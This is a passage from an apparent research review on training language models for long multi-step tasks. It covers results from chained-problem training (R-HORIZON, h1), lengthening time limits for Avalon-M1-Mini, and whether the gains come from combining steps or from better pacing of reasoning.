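The differences are in the direction the MIT researchers' suggestion predicts, with the largest proportional gains on measures of coordination. But the percentages fit a sample of only 60 cases, which would make the last row a difference between five successes and none. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B met all goals in 5.0% of cases.

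Yu and colleagues also tested the ordered training on tasks longer than any used in training. The longest training task took 14 tool calls, while tasks in one test set took 16 to 18 and those in the other took 24 to 28. As training moved to higher levels, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters passed a growing share of the checks on both sets, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on the longer set late in training. These scores count partial progress, so they can't be converted into the log-odds of completing a task.

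The largest model trained in these studies is Avalon-M1-Mini, with 120 billion parameters. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained it to work as a team of agents, raising the time limit for each attempt from two hours to just over five during 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. They did no comparison run with a fixed time limit, and they note that they did not systematically measure how shorter early attempts affected training efficiency. The experiment shows that training with a lengthening limit can work for a fairly large model, but not that the lengthening caused the improvement or that long tasks gained most.

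### Combining steps or pacing the work?

Even when training on longer sequences clearly helps, the model may be learning something other than how to combine steps. The error analysis in *R-HORIZON* found that models seldom made mistakes when passing an answer from one problem to the next. As the chains of problems grew longer, models made many more mistakes within individual problems and often stopped before reaching the last one. They also spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems.

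After pair training, the model wrote shorter answers to chains, spread its reasoning more sensibly across the problems, and looked back at earlier problems more often. Better pacing could therefore account for much of the gain, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models lose accuracy on groups of unrelated questions because they reason less about each one.

A small trial by He and colleagues raises the same doubt. It used function calls, the structured requests that a language model sends to other software. Training on tasks that needed one call transferred poorly to tasks that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both. But the several calls could run in parallel, so none needed another's result. A model can apparently benefit from practice on longer tasks even when the parts are independent.

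A more decisive experiment would train one model on linked problems and another on equally long lists of unrelated problems. If both improved equally on linked tests, the benefit would come from practice with length. If the model trained on linked problems improved more, that would be evidence for a separate skill in combining steps.

### How far the results apply to larger models and real work

*h1* and *R-HORIZON* trained models with only 3 to 7 billion parameters on chained problems, and models this small may have unusual difficulty with the links between problems. Larger models sometimes have little trouble with them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 94% of single problems from AIME 2024 and 69% of chains of five, close to the 72% expected if the problems were independent. On AIME 2025, however, it solved 92% of single problems but only 29% of chains of five, compared with an expected 67%.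 Strong models from 2025 could therefore still have gained from chain training on some problems, but the gains in small models are a poor guide to how much.

Mistakes are also much harder to recover from in artificial chains than in most work. A single wrong number makes the final answer wrong, and the model gets no sign of the error. An agent that writes software can run its program, see an error and fix it. This may be one reason the slope is about −7 for the school-problem chains but around −2 for METR's software tasks. Training for real work may need to teach recovery from mistakes, which training on chains with a reward only for the final answer does at best indirectly.

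Some of the benefit extends beyond artificial chains. After training on chains of school problems, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 69.2% of ordinary MATH-500 problems, up from 64.2%, while standard training on single school problems raised its score only to 66.2%. On AIME 2024, its score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after standard training. Motwani and colleagues suggest that these problems contain hidden chains. The gain in log-odds was larger on AIME, the harder test (0.78 against 0.22), as expected from a flattening rotation if harder problems have longer chains, but the two tests differ in many other ways.

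Transfer was weaker when a task required skills the model had not practised. He and colleagues found that their sequence-trained model improved only modestly on multidimensional data structures and on everyday stories that it first had to translate into a formal problem. Practice on artificial sequences would probably supply only part of what a model lacks for tasks like the MIT survey's week-long leadership programme, which require professional knowledge as well as many connected decisions.
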